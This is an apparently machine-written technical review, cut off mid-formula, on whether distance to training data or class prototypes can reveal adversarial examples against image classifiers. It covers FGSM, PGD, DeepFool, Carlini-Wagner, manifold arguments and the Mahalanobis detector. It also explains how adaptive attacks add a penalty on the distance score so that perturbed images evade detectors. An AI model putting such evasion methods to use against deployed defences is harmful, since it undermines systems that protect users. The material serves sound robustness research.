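# Can distance to training data or prototypes reveal adversarial examples?

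## Adversarial examples, confidence and how a distance detector works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it as something else after an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for the eye to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers are still studying how widespread it is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

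One defence against adversarial examples is to try to detect them without changing the model. A distance detector measures how far an input lies from the training data, or from a smaller set of reference points that represent the data, and flags the input if the distance is large. The best-known distance detectors are years old, but researchers still compare new methods with them. For example, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method with two detectors, one based on distances to class averages and the other on the geometry of an input's nearest neighbours. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the results may not carry over to text, sound or network traffic.

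### Classifiers, features and softmax confidence

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, x, and returns one label from a fixed set. Two datasets appear throughout this literature. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks and frogs. Each x in CIFAR-10 therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1.

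A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The outputs of an intermediate layer are called its activations. The activations of the last hidden layer form a vector φ(x), the features of the input, and the space of these vectors is called the feature space. It typically has about a thousand dimensions, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). Pictures of the same class tend to cluster there. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in such a space were as easy to interpret as single units, which is some reason to measure distances in the whole space rather than inspect activations one at a time.

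From the features the network computes one score per class, the logits z₁, …, zₘ. The softmax function turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The predicted label is the class with the largest pᵢ, and that largest value is the softmax confidence. It depends only on the differences between logits, although people read it as the probability that the label is correct. With two classes, logits of 10 and 6 give a confidence of 98.2%, and so do logits of −10 and −14. If the lower logits in the second case meant that the picture resembled neither class, the confidence would not show it.

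The softmax exponential also magnifies modest differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Softmax confidence still tended to be lower on wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs than on correct answers, often by enough to tell the groups apart. It has since served as the baseline that a distance detector has to beat.

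### What counts as a small change

Write C(x) for the label that the network assigns to x, and suppose that this label is correct. An adversarial example is then x + δ such that

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give.

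The definition depends on how we measure the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.66, while shifting one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both. The first change is therefore smaller by L∞ but larger by L2, so a perturbation budget is only meaningful if it names the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but acknowledge that neither matches human vision exactly.

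Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a small change can matter because its effects add up across many inputs. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, pushing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n. The L∞ norm of the change stays at ε no matter how large n is. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so with ε = 0.03 the total rises by about 92 times the average weight size.

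Random changes to an image mostly cancel out, so they do far less damage than changes computed to cause errors. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. This is a problem for detecting attacks by pixel distance, because the harmless noisy image lies much farther from the original than the harmful one. The remaining hope is that the attack stands out somewhere inside the network, where the small changes have added up.

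### Four standard attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as an optimisation problem. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that maximises L(x + δ, y). Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.

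Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value up or down by ε in a single step, according to the sign of the gradient. This crude change is often enough to cause a misclassification. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the allowed region around the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. It usually starts from a random point in that region, and an attacker can run it several times. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

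*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest perturbation that moves an input out of its correct class. If the boundary between two classes is flat, a formula gives the shortest step across it. For a real network, DeepFool treats the boundary as flat near the current point, takes the step that the formula gives, and repeats until the label changes. The resulting perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

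The Carlini-Wagner attack also seeks a small change, but through a trade-off. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′),

where x′ is the altered image and ℓ shrinks as the logit of the attacker's chosen class overtakes the others. A search over c finds the balance at which the label changes at little cost in distance. The attacker can also demand that the chosen class lead by some margin, which yields a larger change and a more confident mistake.

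DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner without its optional confidence margin, stop just past the decision boundary, where two classes are nearly tied and confidence is low. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has flipped and usually ends deep inside the wrong class. A detector can catch examples from one attack and miss those from another, so a detection rate should be reported with the name of the attack.

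### The detector in four steps

Softmax compares the classes with one another, while a distance can measure how closely the input resembles anything in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues state that confidence should be low for an input far from the training examples, so one may as well measure that distance.

An early test by Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea look promising. They used a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, a classifier whose confidence falls with distance from a central point for each class. FGSM still made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images, so a simple cut-off on confidence would have caught most of them. However, the network was a poor classifier, and the deeper versions they tried either trained badly or lost their resistance. FGSM is also designed only to raise the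 loss, not to produce high-confidence mistakes.

Later detectors mostly keep an ordinary classifier and add the distance calculation beside it. Building one takes four choices.

1. Choose a space. It may be the raw pixels, the feature space, or the activations of several layers together.
2. Choose reference points. These may be all the stored training examples, the average feature vector μₖ of each class k, or points that the network learns during training. A point that stands for a class, whether an average or a learned one, is a prototype.
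3. Choose a distance score s(x), which grows as x lies farther from the reference points. With class averages and Euclidean distance, s(x) is the smallest of the values ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖. A common alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the space so that a step counts for more in directions in which the training data vary little.
4. Choose a threshold τ, and flag x whenever s(x) > τ.

The threshold τ usually comes from clean data alone. Given the scores of 10,000 ordinary images, for example, one can set τ so that 500 of them exceed it. The false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags, is then 5% on those images and should be close to 5% on new ones from the same source. Five per cent is a common choice, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses it.

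The images used to set the threshold must not be the ones used to compute the reference points. The reference points are averages fitted to particular images, so those images lie closer to them than new images do, and a threshold based on those images is too low. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reports that this error made one variant of the Mahalanobis detector look robust against attack. The variant was flagging most inputs, including attacks, and its real false positive rate was 77%.

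### Attacks and unfamiliar inputs are different targets

Papers often present distance detectors as a way to catch both adversarial examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. OOD inputs come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and adversarial examples can both lead a network to make confident but wrong predictions. An OOD input may belong to none of the network's classes, and it can lie any distance from the training data. An adversarial example normally starts as an ordinary picture of a known class and, by definition, stays within ε of that picture. It can look distant only if the perturbation grows as it passes through the network. An attacker can also search for a different perturbation once a detector is installed, whereas ordinary OOD inputs,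 such as images of house numbers, do not adapt to the detector.

Borji's measurements show that a detector's performance on out-of-distribution images can differ greatly from its performance on adversarial examples. He used a network trained on CIFAR-10 and set each detector's threshold at a 5% false positive rate on held-out clean images. A Mahalanobis detector in feature space flagged 98% of PGD attacks and 70% of images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A detector based on softmax confidence flagged 53% of the house numbers but none of the PGD attacks, a failure that testing on house numbers alone would have missed. The PGD attacks were not designed to evade either detector.

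### What a detection rate is worth

A detection rate depends on the threshold, since lowering τ flags more attacks but also more ordinary inputs. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false positive rate). As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

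AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false positive rate. A detector that scores 95% of attacks above every clean image and the remaining 5% below every clean image has an AUROC of 0.95, and it can catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms. A detector that scores every attack above 95% of clean images but below the top 5% also has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. For security problems, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends looking at ROC curves only up to the false positive rate that the user could tolerate.

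That rate may have to be very low, because attacks are presumably rare. Take a detector that catches 98% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, like Borji's against PGD, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 98. There are also 99,900 ordinary inputs, of which it flags 4,995. So 98 of 5,093 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, with a share p of attacks, detection rate D and false positive rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

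pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Raising D to 100% would barely help, since only about 2% of alarms would still be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. This problem doesn't show up on a test set made up half of attacks, because 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Security researchers met this difficulty earlier, in intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore all alarms if most were false. How much this matters for an image classifier depends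 on what happens after an alarm. A 5% false positive rate may be tolerable if the system only asks for a second photograph, but probably not if a person has to investigate each case.

### Two kinds of attacker

A detector-unaware attack is one made against the classifier alone, without regard to any detector. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in their standard forms are all of this kind. An adaptive attack is designed to fool the classifier and pass the detector at once. The attacker needs only a small change to the optimisation problem. In place of the loss alone, the attack maximises

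L(x + δ, y) − λ·s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where λ sets how much weight the distance score gets. *USAD* (2026) tests its own detector with an attack of this form, except that its score applies to a whole batch of images together. If the score is a smooth function of the pixels, as most distances in feature space are, the attacker can follow its gradient just as easily as that of the loss.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they examined. They also consider an attacker with partial knowledge, who knows the detector's type and training method but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that instead. Attacks that fool the substitute often fool the original too, so keeping a detector's parameters secret is weak protection. Serious evaluations are now expected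 to include adaptive tests. *Learning to Verify* attacks each detector through that detector's own score, and *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that try to cause misclassification and evade detection at the same time.

What counts as a reliable detector depends on the attacker. If the attacker doesn't know about the detector, reliability means flagging a high share of attacks, made by named methods within a named budget, at a stated false positive rate on fresh data. Experiments can support that claim directly, but only for the methods tested. A high average detection rate may still not be enough if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of evading detection, the chance that at least one of 35 attempts does so is just over 50%.

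Against an adaptive attacker, the claim must be that for nearly every clean input x with correct label y, and for every permitted change δ (‖δ‖ ≤ ε), either the classifier still predicts y or s(x + δ) > τ. A single δ that violates both conditions defeats the detector on that input. An experiment can prove such a δ exists by finding one. If the search fails, one may still exist, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst case. Ruling it out requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget alters a given prediction or score by more than a stated amount.

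## Distance between raw inputs

The simplest distance detector scores an input by its raw-pixel distance to the nearest training image, so it needs no access to the network. Small attacks barely change this score, because a perturbation cannot change any distance by more than its own length.

### How far a perturbation can move the score

Let x be a clean image, δ a perturbation and r a reference point, such as a training image. By the triangle inequality, the straight route between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so

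‖x + δ − r‖ ≤ ‖x − r‖ + ‖δ‖.

Starting from x + δ instead gives the bound in the other direction. Together,

−‖δ‖ ≤ ‖x + δ − r‖ − ‖x − r‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

This holds for every reference point, so it also holds for the distance to the nearest one and the average distance to the k nearest.

A common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, in the L∞ norm. If an attack changes all 3,072 values in an image by that much, the perturbation's L2 length is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An attack within this budget can therefore change an image's L2 distance to any training image by at most about 1.74.

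The actual change is usually much smaller. Expanding the square gives

‖x + δ − r‖² = ‖x − r‖² + 2δ·(x − r) + ‖δ‖²,

and the middle term vanishes if the perturbation is orthogonal to the line between x and r. For a reference point at distance 10, the new distance is then √(10² + 1.74²), or about 10.15, an increase of only 0.15. An attack computed from the classifier's gradient has no particular reason to point towards or away from a given training image, and in 3,072 dimensions two unrelated directions are almost orthogonal. So 0.15 is a more realistic figure than 1.74. An attacker who knew r could cancel even this increase by tilting the perturbation about five degrees towards it.

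The distance of 10 is close to distances measured in practice. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.1284 between a CIFAR-10 validation image and its nearest training image, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 0.0321, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 9.9. The distance from an ordinary new image to the training data is therefore nearly six times the length of the longest permitted perturbation.

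An attack exceeds the threshold τ only if the clean image already scored above τ − ‖δ‖. Suppose clean distances are normally distributed with mean 9.6 and standard deviation 2.5. The standard deviation is an assumption, but together with the mean it matches the measured 9.9. A 5% false positive rate then puts τ at about 13.7. Orthogonal perturbations of full length would raise the share of flagged images from 5% to about 5.5%. Even if every perturbation pointed straight away from the nearest training image, the detector would flag at most 17% of attacks.

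Harmless differences can produce large distances. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05 moves it an L2 distance of 2.8, farther than any attack within the budget. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a search for near-copies of test images in a CIFAR-style collection, which found extremely similar pictures separated by a large L2 distance.

Even the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of training images, can be far from clean test images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that CIFAR-10 test images can lie outside the hull, and that moving them onto it appears to alter the depicted objects significantly. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) also reports that images have to change visibly to reach the hull in pixel space. A clean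 image can therefore be farther from the training data than an imperceptible attack could move it.

This argument assumes that the perturbation is small compared with the distances between images, which is not always true of MNIST. The measured squared error between an MNIST image and its nearest neighbour is about 0.017 per value, on a 0 to 1 scale. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model to resist changes of up to 0.3 per value, or 0.09 when squared. Pixel distance may well catch a crude attack of that size. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding squared figures are 0.032 for the nearest neighbour and 0.001 for the attack, so a good result on digits is weak evidence that the method works on photographs.

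### Why well-separated classes do not help the detector

One might suspect that small attacks succeed because pictures of different classes lie close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The smallest distances they found were all more than twice the usual attack budget:

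| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget ε | Training-to-training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The last dataset is a selection of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The figures for this dataset and for SVHN exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

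Such separation makes a robust classifier possible. If all classes lie at least 2r apart, the triangle inequality guarantees that a perturbation shorter than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is still correct. But the proof uses the distance to every picture that could belong to a class, including those that nobody has collected. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists but is hard to learn from examples. One coordinate of the input reveals the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to find. A robust one has to use the other coordinates, and there are too many ways in which these might determine the label.

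A distance threshold depends on how far a new clean image lies from its nearest reference point. After an attack, a CIFAR-10 test image of a cat is still within 0.031 of the clean image and at least 0.189 from every training image of another class. If the network now classifies it as a dog, the network's decision boundary is in the wrong place, but the image's position is not unusual. Distance could reveal the attack only if clean test images of cats lay much closer to the training cats than the size of the perturbation, and nearest-neighbour measurements show that they do not.

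### Distances concentrate in high dimensions

Pixel distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. A squared L2 distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the m terms are independent and similar in size, the sum grows in proportion to m but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √m, so the relative spread shrinks. For example, two CIFAR-sized images of noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have an expected squared distance of 3072/6 = 512. Their distance is about 22.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so nearly all pairs of noise images are about equally far apart.

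Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a much more general result in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Let D be the distance from a random query to a random data point in m dimensions, and let p be any positive constant. If the variance of Dᵖ divided by the square of its mean goes to zero as m grows, then for a fixed number of data points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. The dimensions need not be independent. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the absolute gap between the farthest and nearest distances need not shrink, and can even grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the nearest distance.

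The effect appears even at fairly low dimensions. In simulations with a million evenly distributed points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. They also tested colour histograms of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15% of queries, at least half the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour.

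Distances stay informative in high dimensions if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, or if the data vary in only a few ways. When Beyer and colleagues placed points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast between near and far stayed as strong as in two dimensions. Natural images are probably closer to data that vary in only a few ways than to noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the pictures in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the measure.

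This restores some contrast between near and far pictures, but it doesn't make a small attack stand out. Even among the noise images, an orthogonal perturbation of length 1.74 adds only 0.07 to a distance that already varies by 0.24. Low dimensionality does, however, offer something better to measure distance from.

### Attacks that leave the surface of natural images

Suppose that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, of about 20 dimensions inside the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. If a detector could measure the distance to this surface rather than to scattered examples on it, a clean image would score zero, and an attack that left the surface at a right angle would score ‖δ‖, the length of its perturbation. A perturbation of length 1.74, too small to notice beside a distance of 10, would then be easy to detect. This is the best argument for detecting attacks from raw inputs,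 but it requires that attacks leave the surface and that a detector can locate it.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, measured the direction of adversarial perturbations on data whose surface they knew exactly. Their two classes were concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. They placed the circles in spaces of increasing dimension, which gave between 1 and 500 directions perpendicular to the circles. They trained networks on 1,000 points per circle and attacked them with an L2 version of FGSM. With one perpendicular direction, 88% of the perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of it. With 10, 100 and 500 perpendicular directions, the shares were 97%, 96% and 93%. Robustness fell steadily as they added directions, although the circles stayed the same.

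Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found the same with images. They generated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, shears and changes of scale, so they knew the whole surface the images lie on. After a PGD attack, they searched for the point on this surface closest to the adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the distance to the surface was about ‖δ‖. A rougher test on EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST, gave the same result.

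*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) partly explains this. It proves that when the data lie on a flat surface, training leaves a two-layer ReLU network with large gradients perpendicular to that surface, so small perturbations in those directions can change the network's answer. The gradients are larger when the surface has fewer dimensions. They remain after training because each training step changes the first layer's weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary. In all other directions the weights keep their random starting values, and the network stays sensitive to changes that were absent from the training data.

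Measurements on trained image classifiers fit this account. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and raised the class probability to sample the inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. The region of such inputs had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, by the same measure that puts natural images at about 10. It nearly fills the pixel space, so almost any picture has a point of the wrong class nearby. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found the decision boundary close by in as many as 50 mutually perpendicular directions. A 20-dimensional surface has no room for 50 such directions, so many of these perturbations must leave it.

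Locating the surface from a finite training set is harder. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell needed 450 samples to cover two flat squares so that every point was within a distance of 1 of a sample. Halving that distance took 1,682 samples, and halving it again took 6,498. Each halving roughly quadruples the number of samples needed in two dimensions and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions. If CIFAR-10 images fill a 20-dimensional surface evenly, reducing the distance to the nearest neighbour from 9.9 to 1.74 would take about 10¹⁵ times as many training images.

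A detector can try to fill the gaps between examples, for instance with flat patches or a density model that learns how probable each picture is. In their EMNIST test, Stutz and colleagues used flat patches through 50 nearest neighbours, but they centred each patch on the clean original. In the font experiment, they also took the letter and font from the original, which a detector never sees. Their results are good evidence about where attacks move pictures, but they don't show that a detector could recognise an attack from the altered picture alone. For real data, the directions off the surface are also uncertain. According to *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), simple methods can mistake directions off a curved surface for directions along it.

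### Attacks that stay on the surface

Even an exact measure of distance to the surface would not catch every attack. Stutz and colleagues also trained generators that turn a short code into a picture of a given class, then searched for small changes to the code, rather than to the pixels, that made the classifier fail. These attacks were harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every dataset tested. Some removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On EMNIST they lay closer to the estimated surface than ordinary attacks did, so a detector that measures this distance would be more likely to miss them.

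Stutz and colleagues regard on-surface attacks as ordinary mistakes that someone has searched for. Training on more data reduced both the test error and the success of on-surface attacks, but barely affected ordinary attacks. The evidence is weaker for complex images. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the generators were poor and most on-surface attacks looked unrealistic.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, so that the data surface was known exactly. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. The closest pair among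 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. A detector that measured distance to the sphere would score all of these attacks at zero, and the attacks would hardly change the distance to the nearest training point.

They also proved that rare errors have to be close to most points on such a sphere. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

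Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors a hundred thousand times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

Distance can still classify the spheres robustly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. Linking all points less than about 1.5 apart joins those on the inner sphere into a single connected group and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. A small perturbation does not change this. As with Yang and colleagues' image classes, distances are enough to find the right label, but they do not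 make the inputs that the network misclassifies look unusual.

Later work has mostly found the sphere bound less important for real images. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) extended this kind of argument to a generative model of CIFAR-10. It predicts that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes of at most a tenth of the image's norm. But *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested the underlying geometry, called concentration of measure, on real datasets and found that it was not the only cause of vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered an earlier estimate of the unavoidable error under attack from 18.1% to 6.3% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. It concluded that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability on the image benchmarks studied.

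These estimates ignore which label each picture has, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that they therefore misstate the real limit. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. On-surface errors may therefore be avoidable for real images, although the attacks Stutz and colleagues found do not depend on the bound.

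## Distance to class averages in feature space

A perturbation too small to stand out in pixel distance can still move an image far in feature space, because its effects add up from layer to layer. The best-known detector based on feature-space distance is the Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It compares an input's features with the average features of each class and works with an already trained classifier.

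### Class means and one shared covariance

The detector starts from the features φ(xᵢ) of N training images and the class means μₖ. It subtracts from each image's features the mean of its own class, μ(yᵢ), and computes the covariance matrix of what remains:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − μ(yᵢ)) (φ(xᵢ) − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the variance of each feature within a class, and the other entries record which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class k is

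d²ₖ(x) = (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ),

and the distance score s(x) is the smallest of these values over all classes. Multiplying by S⁻¹ amounts to dividing each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so the detector counts distance in standard deviations.

All classes share one covariance matrix, S, because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate one for each class. One of Lee and colleagues' networks has 512 features, so S has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, has 50,000 training images in total but only 500 per class.

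Lee and colleagues justify the score by its link to the softmax. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ and covariance S, and that all classes are equally common. The probability of class k is then proportional to exp(−d²ₖ/2), where

d²ₖ = φᵀS⁻¹φ − 2μₖᵀS⁻¹φ + μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The other two terms form a linear function of φ, as do the logits computed by a network's last layer. A softmax classifier therefore behaves like this Gaussian model with the first term missing. The Mahalanobis score keeps that term, which grows as the features move far out in any direction.

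Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also use features that are far from Gaussian. To check the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest d²ₖ and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. So the nearest mean is usually that of the correct class. But the threshold relies on clean images rarely lying far from their nearest mean, and classification accuracy is weak evidence of that.

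### A two-dimensional example

For example, a network might have two features and two classes, with class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.04. The squared distance from a point (a, b) to the first mean is a² + b²/0.04. A threshold of 5.99 gives a false positive rate of about 5%, since 5% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies beyond that squared distance. The last column below gives the softmax confidence under the same model.

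| Point | Position | Squared distance to nearest mean | Result | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Beside the first class | 25 | Flagged | 99.97% |
| (2, 0) | Halfway between the means | 4 | Passes | 50% |
| (9, 0) | Beyond the second class | 25 | Flagged | Over 99.99% |
| (4, 0) | On the second mean | 0 | Passes | 99.97% |

In Euclidean distance, the point (0, 1) is closer to a class mean than (2, 0) is. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because a step of 1 in the second feature is five standard deviations.

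Suppose that an attacker starts from a clean image at (0, 0) and that the classifier changes its answer where the first feature exceeds 2. An attack such as DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, might end at (2.1, 0), where it scores 3.6 and is not flagged. An attack such as PGD, which keeps increasing the loss, might overshoot to (9, 0), where the detector flags it. An attack that drifts sideways while crossing the boundary, say to (3, 1), scores 26. Detection would depend on where an attack stops. Softmax confidence has the opposite weakness because it is low in the gap between the classes and very high at (9, 0).

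This explanation is possible but needs to be tested by the experiments below. It depends on how far apart the classes are. With means at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the midpoint would score 25, and the detector would flag an attack that stopped there. In real feature spaces, clean images vary along many more dimensions, which leaves more room for an attack to pass. If 512 features followed the Gaussian model exactly, the squared distances of clean images would average 512, and a 5% false positive rate would put the threshold at about 566. Stopping halfway between two means that are D standard deviations apart would add D²/4 to the squared distance on average. The classes could therefore be nearly 15 standard deviations apart before a typical attack that stopped halfway crossed the threshold.

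The point (4, 0) is a more basic problem because an attack that reaches the average of the wrong class looks ordinary. An attacker who knows the detector can aim for that average. Borji reduced the detection of one kind of attack from 100% to 0% by adding a small penalty on the distance.

### Adjusting the input and combining layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the basic score. The first nudges the input towards its nearest class before scoring it:

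x̂ = x − η·sign(∇ₓ d²(x)).

Here d² is the squared distance to the nearest class mean and η is a small step size. The formula resembles FGSM, except that the step reduces this distance. The step helps detection if it reduces the distance more for clean inputs than for abnormal ones.

The second refinement uses several layers. At the end of each block of layers, the detector averages every feature map, a grid of activations, to a single number. It then computes class means, a covariance matrix, a nudge and a distance score sₗ(x) separately for each of these layers. The final score is the weighted sum Σₗ αₗsₗ(x). Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated abnormal inputs, including DeepFool attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, from normal ones better than the last layer did.

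Lee and colleagues measured how much each refinement helps, using a CIFAR-10 network and photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. At a 5% false positive rate, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Adding only the nudge raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 92%, adding only the other layers raised it to 91%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

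The weights αₗ come from logistic regression, which needs labelled examples of both kinds of input. It looks for weights and a constant b such that

1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σₗ αₗsₗ(x)))

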